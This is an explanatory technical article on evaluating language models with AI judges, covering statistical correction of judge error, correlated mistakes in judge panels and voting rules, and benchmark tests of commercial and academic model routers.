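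A judge's error rates can differ between models A and B because A's mistakes are subtle and well written while B's are obvious, or because the judge prefers A's style, which resembles the judge's own. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) describes a more surprising case. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every model under test gets right everything that the judge gets right, plus some more. Each extra right answer disagrees with the judge's answer and is marked wrong, so the best model ranks last.

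A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge matches the true labels 85% of the time and nothing else is known about its errors, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only when their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found such a reversal in real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, Youden's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

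| Biology questions | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The shared correction turned a small true lead into a large deficit, with an interval that would look convincing. Separate corrections avoided the false result but were too imprecise to be useful. Fiedler shows that the error from a mismatch grows as J shrinks, because the formula also divides the mismatch by J.

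On mathematics questions the two models were practically tied, and the difference between their J values was small enough to be due to chance. But the shared correction put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, again with an interval that excluded a tie. Similar-looking error rates are therefore not enough to justify a shared correction when two models are close.

Checking a judge's error rates on each model's outputs takes many labels, particularly for good models. In the Singapore study, experts labelled all 873 comments by Claude Opus 3 and found only 40 invalid ones, too few to measure the judge's specificity precisely.

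### Combining many verdicts with a few labels

Another approach measures the judge's overall error directly, without using sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for any situation with a few trusted labels and many machine predictions.

Say a judge has passed 87.6% of 10,000 answers from one model. People then label 200 of these, chosen at random, and find 60% of them right, while the judge passed 87.5% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate was 27.5 points too high on this sample, so the developer subtracts 27.5 from 87.6 and estimates that 60.1% of all the answers are right. The labelled answers must be a random sample of that model's output. If the developer had added known failures to them, the subtraction would be wrong.

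This method can give a wider interval than the labels alone when the judge is poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fix this in *PPI++* by adding a weight:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on everything − judge's pass rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The procedure picks the weight that makes the estimate most precise, and this weight is small when the judge is weak.

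The table compares the lenient judge with the better one from the first section. It applies the published formulas to a model that is right 60% of the time, with 10,000 verdicts and a random sample of 200 human labels.

| Method | Sensitivity 96%, specificity 25% | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 87.6% ± 0.6 | 66.0% ± 0.9 |
| Correction formula | 60% ± 21 | 60% ± 9 |
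| 200 human labels alone | 60% ± 6.8 | 60% ± 6.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% ± 6.9 | 60% ± 5.9 |
| PPI++ | 60% ± 6.5 | 60% ± 5.4 |

The raw pass rate has by far the smallest margin, but it is the only wrong answer in the table. PPI++ is the best default when the labelled outputs are a random sample from the model under test. The correction formula is still useful when they aren't, for example when the gold set contains extra failures or comes from an earlier batch with a different share of right answers.

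Fiedler's results mostly support this. On the mathematics questions, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference. On biology it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, which fell outside its interval (5.9 to 23.7). Because the judge was so weak on biology, PPI++ relied almost entirely on the labelled questions, and those probably happened to favour Gemma.

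*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a newer method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. This could help when a judge grades some types of question well and others poorly.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues asked how far any such method could go. If the developer labels a random sample and wants an unbiased estimate, the most that a judge can do is multiply the value of each label by

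1 ÷ (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They prove that no unbiased method can beat this using only the labels and the judge's pass-or-fail verdicts, however many verdicts there are. For the lenient judge in the table the factor is 1.11, so 200 labels do the work of 222. For the better judge it is 1.63, and they do the work of about 325.

The main result concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels no more often than the new model is right, using the judge can reduce the number of true labels needed by at most half.

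Suppose, for example, that a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge grades 95% of both the right and the wrong answers correctly. The judge will flag about 48 of the 50 wrong answers, but also about 48 of the 950 right ones. Half of its flags are false, and it takes human labels to find that out. The factor here is 1.8, even though 95% agreement sounds excellent.

In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, the savings were usually well under half. With plain verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when the strongest models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead raised the factor a little, to slightly over 2 for one moderately weaker model too.

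The limit is looser when the judge is clearly better at grading than the model is at its own task. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the number of human labels needed to an eighth. This might happen when a strong model grades a cheap one, or when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. But for a new top model, a developer should plan for nearly as many human labels as if there were no judge.

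### What to report

Official guidance doesn't yet settle how to present judge-based scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, lists analysing and reporting results as one of its three parts but doesn't mention judge errors. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on AI 800-2 and tells evaluators to check a grader's bias, but excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

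In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST proposes better statistical models of the uncertainty in benchmark scores. Its examples are benchmarks with answer keys, such as GPQA-Diamond, so the uncertainty comes from the questions and the models, not a judge.

Fiedler's checklist is more specific. Together with the problems above, it suggests that a report should give:

- the exact judge model and its instructions
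- the raw pass rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction
- the size of the gold set, how the evaluators chose it, and whether each model had its own
- the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J for each model, with the counts behind them
- a 95% interval, with a note of whether it covers the test answers, the gold set and repeated runs of the judge
- for a comparison, an interval for the difference itself, calculated on the same questions for both models.

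A report can fit most of this in a few lines that let readers see how little the judge contributed. For the lenient judge, it could state: "The judge passed 87.6% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 200 with human labels, it passed 115 of 120 right answers and 60 of 80 wrong ones (J = 0.21). Using PPI++, we estimate the true rate at 60% ± 6.5 points."

Fiedler sets no minimum for J, but if it is low or differs clearly between the models, he advises evaluators to weaken the claim rather than pick whichever method gives the most favourable number. For the biology questions, an evaluator relying on the judge would have had to conclude that it was unclear which model was better.

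## Combining several judges or answers

A developer whose judge is wrong too often may add more judges and take a majority vote. Real panels are much less accurate than they would be if their judges made independent mistakes, because AI models tend to make the same ones. With independent mistakes, if five judges were each right 80% of the time, at least three of them would be right 94% of the time. With 15 such judges, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about juries in 1785, and it also applies to several models answering a question.

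### What correlation does to a vote

Suppose N judges are each right with probability p, and each scores 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of one judge's score is p(1 − p), and averaging N independent scores divides it by N. If every pair of judges has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is instead

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The *effective number of judges* is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance:

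N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 15 judges and a correlation (ρ) of 0.4, the effective number of independent judges is 15 ÷ 6.6, or about 2.3. Adding judges brings this number closer to 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here, but never past it.

Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If they judge independently, their majority verdict is right about 94% of the time. If they instead all give the same verdict on 40% of items and judge independently on the rest, every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.4, and the majority is right about 89% of the time. Adding judges cannot raise this above 92%, because the panel is only as accurate as one judge on the 40% of items where they all give the same verdict.

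### How alike the mistakes are

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

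Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers but that voting can't recover them. The first claim is doubtful, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Models scoring under 60% lowered the vote's accuracy, since their votes counted as much as Gemini's. But if the 15 models had the same scores and made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right over 98% of the time, so shared mistakes explain most of the shortfall.

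*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows how much better a group of models can look when it is given answer options. On 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, there were essentially none that every model got wrong. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong. Judges that can only pass or fail an output have two options, so at least one judge in a group will often be right by luck.

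Earlier research found shared mistakes across many more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 60% on a leaderboard with 71 models and 42% on another with 349 models, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

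Shared mistakes affect judging as well as voting. When Kim and colleagues marked models against another model's answers, weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with that model were marked correct. The method also understated the scores of stronger models.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that all nine judges they tested gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Their similarity measure, which is related to Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Llama was more accurate,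 getting 51% right on the multiple-choice version of the questions, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Newer models are no more independent of one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

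People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that the judges share. But on items where at least 80 of 100 people had chosen the same label, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on the same three collections of items and found an effective number of 2.0 to 2.2. Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would limit any panel of them to the equivalent of about 2.2 or 2.6 independent judges.

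### Averaging numbers

Panels that average scores or estimates have the same weakness. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates, and they tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions. Averaging their estimates left the bias about as large, but would have cut it by a factor of nearly four if the errors had been independent. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models had an average correlation of 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters.

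A small panel can still help when judges have different biases. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that averaging two to five judges' ratings of sentiment and toxicity reduced bias. Adding the second judge helped most, and each further judge helped less.

### Judges from different companies

Using judges from different companies, the usual remedy for shared mistakes, helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude and Gemini. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

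Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may achieve little. If two judges wrongly pass shares e₁ and e₂ of the bad outputs, the share that both pass is

e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

If two judges each pass 20% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, 4% of bad outputs would get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% would. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and using two judges that each pass 15% of bad outputs reduces it to 6.8%.

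Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. When they paired open-weight models from different families instead of the same one, the correlation between the models fell from 0.36 to 0.26, and the share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A developer should therefore look for accuracy first, and consider how much judges differ only when choosing between those of similar accuracy.

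### Choosing the members

A majority vote suits judges of similar quality. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models of mixed quality. On average, the vote was less accurate than the trio's best member, by 10 points on a hard benchmark and 2 points on easier ones. Voting removes mistakes that only one member makes, but also right answers that only the best member finds.

When models were similarly accurate, combining answers from three different models scored an average of 2.7 points higher than combining three answers from the best model. Answers from repeated runs of one model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 for answers from different models. On mathematics, the advantage of using different models was smaller and could have been due to chance.

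*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proposes building a panel one model at a time, each time adding the model whose answers provide the most new information about the right answer. On medical questions, five models chosen this way were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The best model alone was wrong about 17% of the time, so adding the other four helped very little. A variant that penalised overlap too heavily included GPT-4.1-nano, one of the weakest models available, and did worse than the five most accurate models.

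Li and colleagues checked every possible panel of five or seven from their 32 judges. The panel made up of the most accurate judges was never the best. Replacing one or two of its members with judges ranked 15th or lower made the panel more varied and raised its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

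Choosing for difference reduces shared mistakes, but can increase individual ones by admitting weaker judges.

### Weighting the votes

Another option is to keep every judge but give the better ones more weight. If the judges' errors are independent, the best weight for a pass-or-fail judge that is right with probability x is ln(x ÷ (1 − x)). A judge that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. Five of the weaker judges have a combined weight of about 2.0, so they cannot outvote the stronger one.

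Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, generalise this formula to more than two options and estimate each model's accuracy without labels, from how often the models agree. With four older models, the method beat a majority vote on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences between answers | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
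| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.3% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Dropout from a maternal health programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Weighting judges makes it less likely that several weak ones will overrule a strong one, but more likely that the strong one's mistakes will decide the result. Estimating accuracy from agreement is also risky, because judges that make the same mistakes will look accurate.

Weighting the judges improved accuracy only slightly in Kohli's tests, and sometimes reduced it. A method that infers each judge's pattern of errors without labels raised the panel's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on one dataset but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on another. Weighting judges by their accuracy on labelled items changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

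### Examining the reasoning where models disagree

Voting ignores the reasoning behind each answer. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system that compares this reasoning. It divides each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps to form a tree, which splits wherever the models diverge. At each split, another model is given the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. The researchers trained this model on examples where the more popular branch was sometimes wrong, to stop it from simply following the majority.

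Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, AgentAuditor was about 3 points more accurate than a majority vote. A judge that read the complete answers did no better than the vote. When the majority was wrong but a minority was right, AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65% of cases on school mathematics and 82% on competition problems.

This method can choose a correct minority answer over a wrong majority, but it can also overturn a correct majority. The overall gain means that it did the first more often than the second. It can't correct a mistake that every model makes. The tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may produce fewer cases where only a minority is correct.

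### Unanimity and vetoes

If accepting bad outputs would do more harm than rejecting good ones, a developer can require every judge to pass an output. In the opposite case, a pass from one judge could be enough. The table applies these rules to three copies of the judge in the hundred-answer example, which passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The last two columns assume, as before, that the judges share one verdict on 40% of items.

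| Rule | Correct answers passed, independent | Incorrect answers passed, independent | Correct answers passed, correlation 0.4 | Incorrect answers passed, correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 90% | 30% |
| All three must pass | 73% | 3% | 80% | 14% |
| Majority must pass | 97% | 22% | 94% | 25% |
| One pass is enough | 99.9% | 66% | 96% | 51% |

Requiring every judge to pass an answer reduces false passes but increases false fails, while requiring only one pass does the reverse. Only the majority rule improves on the single judge in both columns, and the improvement is slight when the judges are correlated. Correlation also makes the unanimity rule less effective, so that it passes 14% of incorrect answers instead of 3%.

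*Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) found the same trade-off when it tested every panel that could be formed from six judges of AI-written code, with code passing only if all the judges on the panel approved it. Panels of four or more passed little bad code but rejected more good code, because each extra judge could veto it.

Letting a few judges veto an answer is a compromise between majority voting and requiring unanimity. Jain and colleagues chose their four-vote threshold for a panel of 14 lenient judges, so developers should set their own threshold using measured error rates.

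### A test to run before paying for a panel

A developer can use the gold set to find out whether a panel is worth its cost:

1. Have every candidate judge grade the same outputs, and record which verdicts are wrong. Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled by about 200 items. More accurate judges need a larger set, because a judge that is right 95% of the time makes only ten mistakes in 200.
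2. For each pair of judges, calculate (share both got wrong − e₁e₂) ÷ √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)), where e₁ and e₂ are now their overall error rates. If two judges each get 50 of 250 outputs wrong, independence predicts about 10 shared mistakes. If they share 26, the correlation is (0.104 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16, or 0.4.
3. Average the correlations over all pairs and calculate the effective number of judges. Repeat this for correct and incorrect outputs separately, because judges may fail independently on good work while all missing the same bad work.
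4. Choose the members and the voting rule on half of the gold set, then compare the panel with the best single judge on the other half.

Kohli advises caution if the effective number of judges is less than half the actual number. This threshold is harder for large panels to meet. At a correlation of 0.39, three judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent judges, which meets the threshold. Nine are equivalent to 2.2, which falls short even though the larger panel provides more information. The formula is better used to estimate how much additional judges would contribute. At that correlation, going from three judges to five adds the equivalent of about 0.27 of an independent judge.

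The last step is necessary because pairwise correlations don't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Three judges could each be right half the time, with zero correlation between any two of them. The majority would be right 75% of the time if either one or all three judges were wrong on every question, but only 25% of the time if either none or two were wrong.

The recorded verdicts also show the most that voting could gain. Chen points out that no rule for picking among the judges' verdicts can be right when all of them are wrong. If the best judge is right on 82% of outputs and all the judges are wrong on 6%, even a perfect rule would be right on only 94%, a gain of 12 percentage points. For questions with several possible answers, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often two models are both wrong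 from how often their answers match when they are. The second rate matters because wrong answers are less likely to win a vote when they differ from each other.

Without a gold set, a developer can still look for contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues give each model two opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventty-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventty-two". If two models each accept both claims, they must share a mistake. This test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding few contradictions doesn't show that the judges are independent.

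## Testing whether a router chooses well

A panel has several models answer the same question. A router picks one model in advance, which costs less, but nobody sees what the other models would have written, so a router can choose badly for months without any visible sign. The most useful test compares the router with a random choice between two models at the same average cost. Researchers ran this test on six commercial routers in August 2026, and none beat the random choice.

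### How a router decides

Most routers have two parts, according to *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A predictor estimates each model's chance of answering the question correctly, and a selector picks a model from those estimates. The predictor learns from past questions that all the models have answered and someone has graded. A simple one finds the past questions most similar to the new one and looks up which models got them right. If cost matters too, a common rule is to choose the model with the highest

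score = chance of success − λ × cost

where λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money.

Suppose a small model costs 0.1 cents per answer and a large one costs 2 cents, and the operator counts one cent as worth 20 percentage points of accuracy. On an easy question, the small model has an 80% chance of answering correctly and the large one 90%. Subtracting the cost from each gives scores of 78 and 50, so the router picks the small model. On a harder question, with chances of 30% and 80%, the scores are 28 and 40, so it picks the large one.

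A router of this kind uses only the question, while a cascade can also use the small model's answer or its confidence in that answer. Moslem and Kelleher note that real systems often combine routing and cascading.

How well a cascade works depends on its check. Suppose the small model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the check is the judge from the first section, which passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. The cascade sends 22 questions to the large model, including eight that the small model had answered correctly, and returns six of the small model's wrong answers to users. The operator also pays for the small model and the judge on every question, and users wait longer when a question goes to the large model.

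### Six commercial routers against a random choice

Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 questions from 17 benchmarks, 100 in each of eight categories, including coding, mathematics, office work and very hard exam questions. They recorded which model each router chose for each question, then ran that model and graded its answer themselves, so that prices and grading were the same for every router. They also graded 26 models on the same questions.

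Their baseline chose at random between Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that its average cost matched each router's. Flash was 1.6 points less accurate than Opus and cost 96% less. The last column of the table uses a different pair, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna and GPT 5.6 Sol.

| Router and setting | Cost per 1,000 questions | Correct | Points above or below random Flash/Opus | Points above or below random Luna/Sol |
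|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter auto, medium | $43 | 76.1% | −5.5 ± 2.1 | −3.9 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter auto, high | $69 | 77.9% | −4.0 ± 2.0 | −2.9 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter auto, extra high | $59 | 78.5% | −3.3 ± 2.0 | −2.2 ± 2.2 |
| OpenRouter beta, medium | $10 | 73.5% | −7.7 ± 2.5 | −4.1 ± 2.5 |
| OpenRouter beta, high | $24 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.5 | −6.1 ± 2.3 |
| OpenRouter beta, extra high | $57 | 79.8% | −2.0 ± 1.9 | −1.0 ± 1.8 |
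| Microsoft Azure, balanced | $16 | 72.8% | −8.4 ± 2.6 | −5.1 ± 2.5 |
| Microsoft Azure, quality | $52 | 79.3% | −2.2 ± 1.9 | −1.3 ± 1.7 |
| Not Diamond, cost | $23 | 72.5% | −8.8 ± 2.7 | −6.0 ± 2.5 |
| Not Diamond, quality | $27 | 77.2% | −4.1 ± 2.2 | −1.6 ± 2.1 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | $69 | 80.9% | −1.0 ± 1.8 | +0.1 ± 2.1 |
| Nadir, two models | $120 | 81.1% | −1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 2.4 |
| Nadir, three models | $115 | 80.6% | −1.8 ± 1.2 | −0.1 ± 2.4 |
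| Orca, adaptive | $29 | 71.0% | −10.5 ± 2.8 | −8.0 ± 2.6 |

Every setting except vLLM's did worse than Flash and Opus by more than the margin of error, and vLLM had the advantage of training on the researchers' own data. Part of the gap reflects timing, because Flash came out less than two weeks before the test and some routers didn't offer it yet. When Wang and colleagues compared each router with a pair of models from its own period, five settings were within the margin of error and nine still did worse.

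The authors work for Fastino Labs, a company in this market, so they have a reason to find fault with other routers. They also chose the pair after seeing how all the models had scored. Some of the routers don't aim for the best trade-off between cost and accuracy. OpenRouter's, for example, picks the models that its users call most often for similar tasks. The questions were all single requests in English from public benchmarks, which may not resemble a company's real traffic. But the baseline is very simple, and an operator should expect a paid router to beat it.

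### What the routers did wrong

Wang and colleagues found four patterns in the routers' choices.

The routers' choices depended little on how difficult a question was. The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the share of the 26 models that got it wrong, then checked whether harder questions went to stronger models. No router scored above 0.2 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means harder questions always went to stronger models.

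In five settings, the router tended to send questions with long answers to cheaper models, even though those questions were usually harder. This saves money because long answers from expensive models cost the most.

Most routers chose by type of question, sending nearly everything from one benchmark to the same model. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2026) describes a router that sent all coding and mathematics questions to the strongest model, even when a simpler model would have been enough. It sent jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety rules) to weaker models, where they are more likely to work.

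Finally, most routers had too many models to choose from. Orca spread the 800 questions over 96 models, most of which were worse value than the best few. Even with exact information about each question's difficulty, a router would have gained at most one point by using more than two well-chosen models.

### Why the hardest questions stay with the cheap model

Wang and colleagues argue that the usual goal, the highest accuracy for a given cost, rewards the first three patterns. They show why with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. It gives each AI model an ability θ and each question a difficulty d on the same scale:

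chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − θ))

A model has a 50% chance on a question whose difficulty equals its ability. If the weak model has an ability of 0 and the strong one an ability of 2, the formula gives:

| Difficulty of the question | Weak model succeeds | Strong model succeeds | Gain from the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (easy) | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 1 (middling) | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
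| 4 (hard) | 2% | 12% | 10 points |
| 6 (very hard) | 0.2% | 2% | under 2 points |

The strong model's advantage is always largest on questions whose difficulty is halfway between the two models' abilities, because both models usually succeed on easy questions and usually fail on very hard ones. In the earlier example, the strong model cost 1.9 cents more, which the operator counted as equal to 38 points of accuracy. A router that weighed the gain against that cost would send only the middling question to the strong model. The same pattern held with real models, where escalating the second-hardest fifth of the questions led to accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth.

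Answer length has a similar effect, since every question counts equally towards accuracy but long answers cost more. Escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers cost 1.5% as much as escalating the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower.

Whether this is a fault depends on what users want. If an answer can only be right or wrong, paying for the stronger model wastes money on questions that both models will fail. Wang and colleagues think users would still want the stronger model to try, though they acknowledge that this is a judgement. Their view seems reasonable for work where a partly correct answer has some value, but less so for short factual questions.

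A router built to show that routers can avoid all four patterns sent questions to Opus if they looked hard and to Flash otherwise. It was no more accurate than random choice at any budget. Perfect knowledge of difficulty didn't help either, because the two models were so close in accuracy that there was little to gain from choosing between them. With a much weaker cheap model, perfect knowledge made the results worse. At $40 per 1,000 questions, sending the hardest questions to the stronger model first scored 6.4 points below random choice, because those questions also had the longest and most expensive answers.

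### Why different routers score about the same

Academic routers have a similar problem. Lu and colleagues compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, without considering cost. The five best methods differed by an average of only 0.22 points. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar past questions, came first or second on every benchmark.

All the routers did much worse than an *oracle*, an imaginary router that sees every model's graded answer before choosing. The best router on each benchmark was 10.6 to 29.4 points behind the oracle. More than half of this gap came from questions that only a few of the models could answer. On those questions, the routers mostly chose whichever model was best overall, which suggests they had learned which models are good in general but not which one suits a particular question. Two routers could disagree on up to 70% of questions and still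 have nearly the same accuracy, because each did better than the other on about the same number of questions.

The researchers increased the training data from 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger model to read the questions and trained the whole system together. These changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average, leaving it about 13 points below the oracle.

Part of this gap may be impossible to close. If two models each have an even chance of getting a certain kind of question right, independently of each other, at least one will be right 75% of the time. The oracle therefore scores 75%, but no router that sees only the question can do better than 50%. Lu and colleagues checked whether such luck explained their results by having the models answer each question ten times and using the majority verdict. About 93% of the gap remained, so most of it comes from consistent differences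 between models. A router may still be unable to predict these differences from the question alone, so they suggest letting it see the beginning of an answer.

Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, estimated how much routers close the gap between the best single model and the oracle. With eight small models on four benchmarks, the best router gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over the best single model, or 7.5% to 14.4% of the oracle's gain. After correcting for the number of routers and models compared, they couldn't rule out that the true gain was zero. In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar types of question when cost was ignored.

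A fixed table that assigns each type of question to one model may capture much of the benefit of routing. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 recent models answer 294 questions of seven types, such as mathematics, coding and extracting data from documents. The best single model got 245 right for $7.69, while the table got 262 right for $3.33. This probably overstates the table's benefit, because Lee chose its models using the same 294 questions. The benefit also depends on models having different strengths, and Wang and colleagues found little sign of that among their 26 models. A developer can cheaply test whether such a table helps before buying or training a router.

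### Paying more for the same answer

Some routers take a spending limit for each question instead of a value for λ, and pick the model with the highest predicted quality within that limit. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that as the limit rises, these routers increasingly choose the most expensive model, even when a cheaper one would do just as well. If a router slightly overrates the expensive model on every question, the error has no effect while the limit rules that model out, but once the limit allows it, the router picks it nearly every time.

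One way to test a router is to measure how much it must spend to be as accurate as the strongest model. On RouterBench, a widely used collection of graded answers, five of seven existing routers never reached that accuracy. The other two did, but they spent 97.5% and 99.5% of the cost of using the strongest model for every question.

Lai and colleagues trained their own router to rank the models for each question and to put the cheaper one first when two were equally good. The router matched the strongest model at 89% of the cost. Most of the saving came from better rankings rather than the rule for ties, since removing that rule raised the cost by only 0.2 points on RouterBench and by 1.5 points or less on three other benchmarks.

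### Grading errors in a router's training

A router learns from graded answers, so a grading error can affect both its training and its test score. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) had four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model answer 51,689 questions, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2. No model got full marks on 17% of the questions, which made them look unsolvable.

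Many of the low marks had other causes. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the researchers had limited the length of answers, which cut off 65% of them. The judge gave the largest model full marks on 58% of the questions, but the model had picked the right option on 82%, according to the answer key. The 82% leaves out answers from which a program couldn't read a choice, though counting those as wrong lowers it only to about 78%. On MedQA, a medical exam, the judge was too generous to the same model, giving it full marks on 89% of the questions when it had got 83% right. Garg and Sagtani think the judge rewarded confident medical prose even when the final choice was wrong.

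These errors change how much a larger model seems to help:

| Gain from using the largest model instead of the smallest | According to the judge | According to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 16 points | 29 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | 51 points | 40 points |

A router trained on the judge's scores could learn to use the large model too rarely for general knowledge questions and too often for medical ones, and a test graded by the same judge would not reveal either mistake.

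The study doesn't measure this damage directly, because its routers trained only on everyday instructions, which have no answer key. All three routers learned to choose the smallest model almost every time. Always choosing that model was correct for 79% of the requests, according to the judge. A router that received random numbers in place of the question did equally well. Giving more weight to the rarer choices made a router use all four models, but it then chose correctly only 42% of the time.

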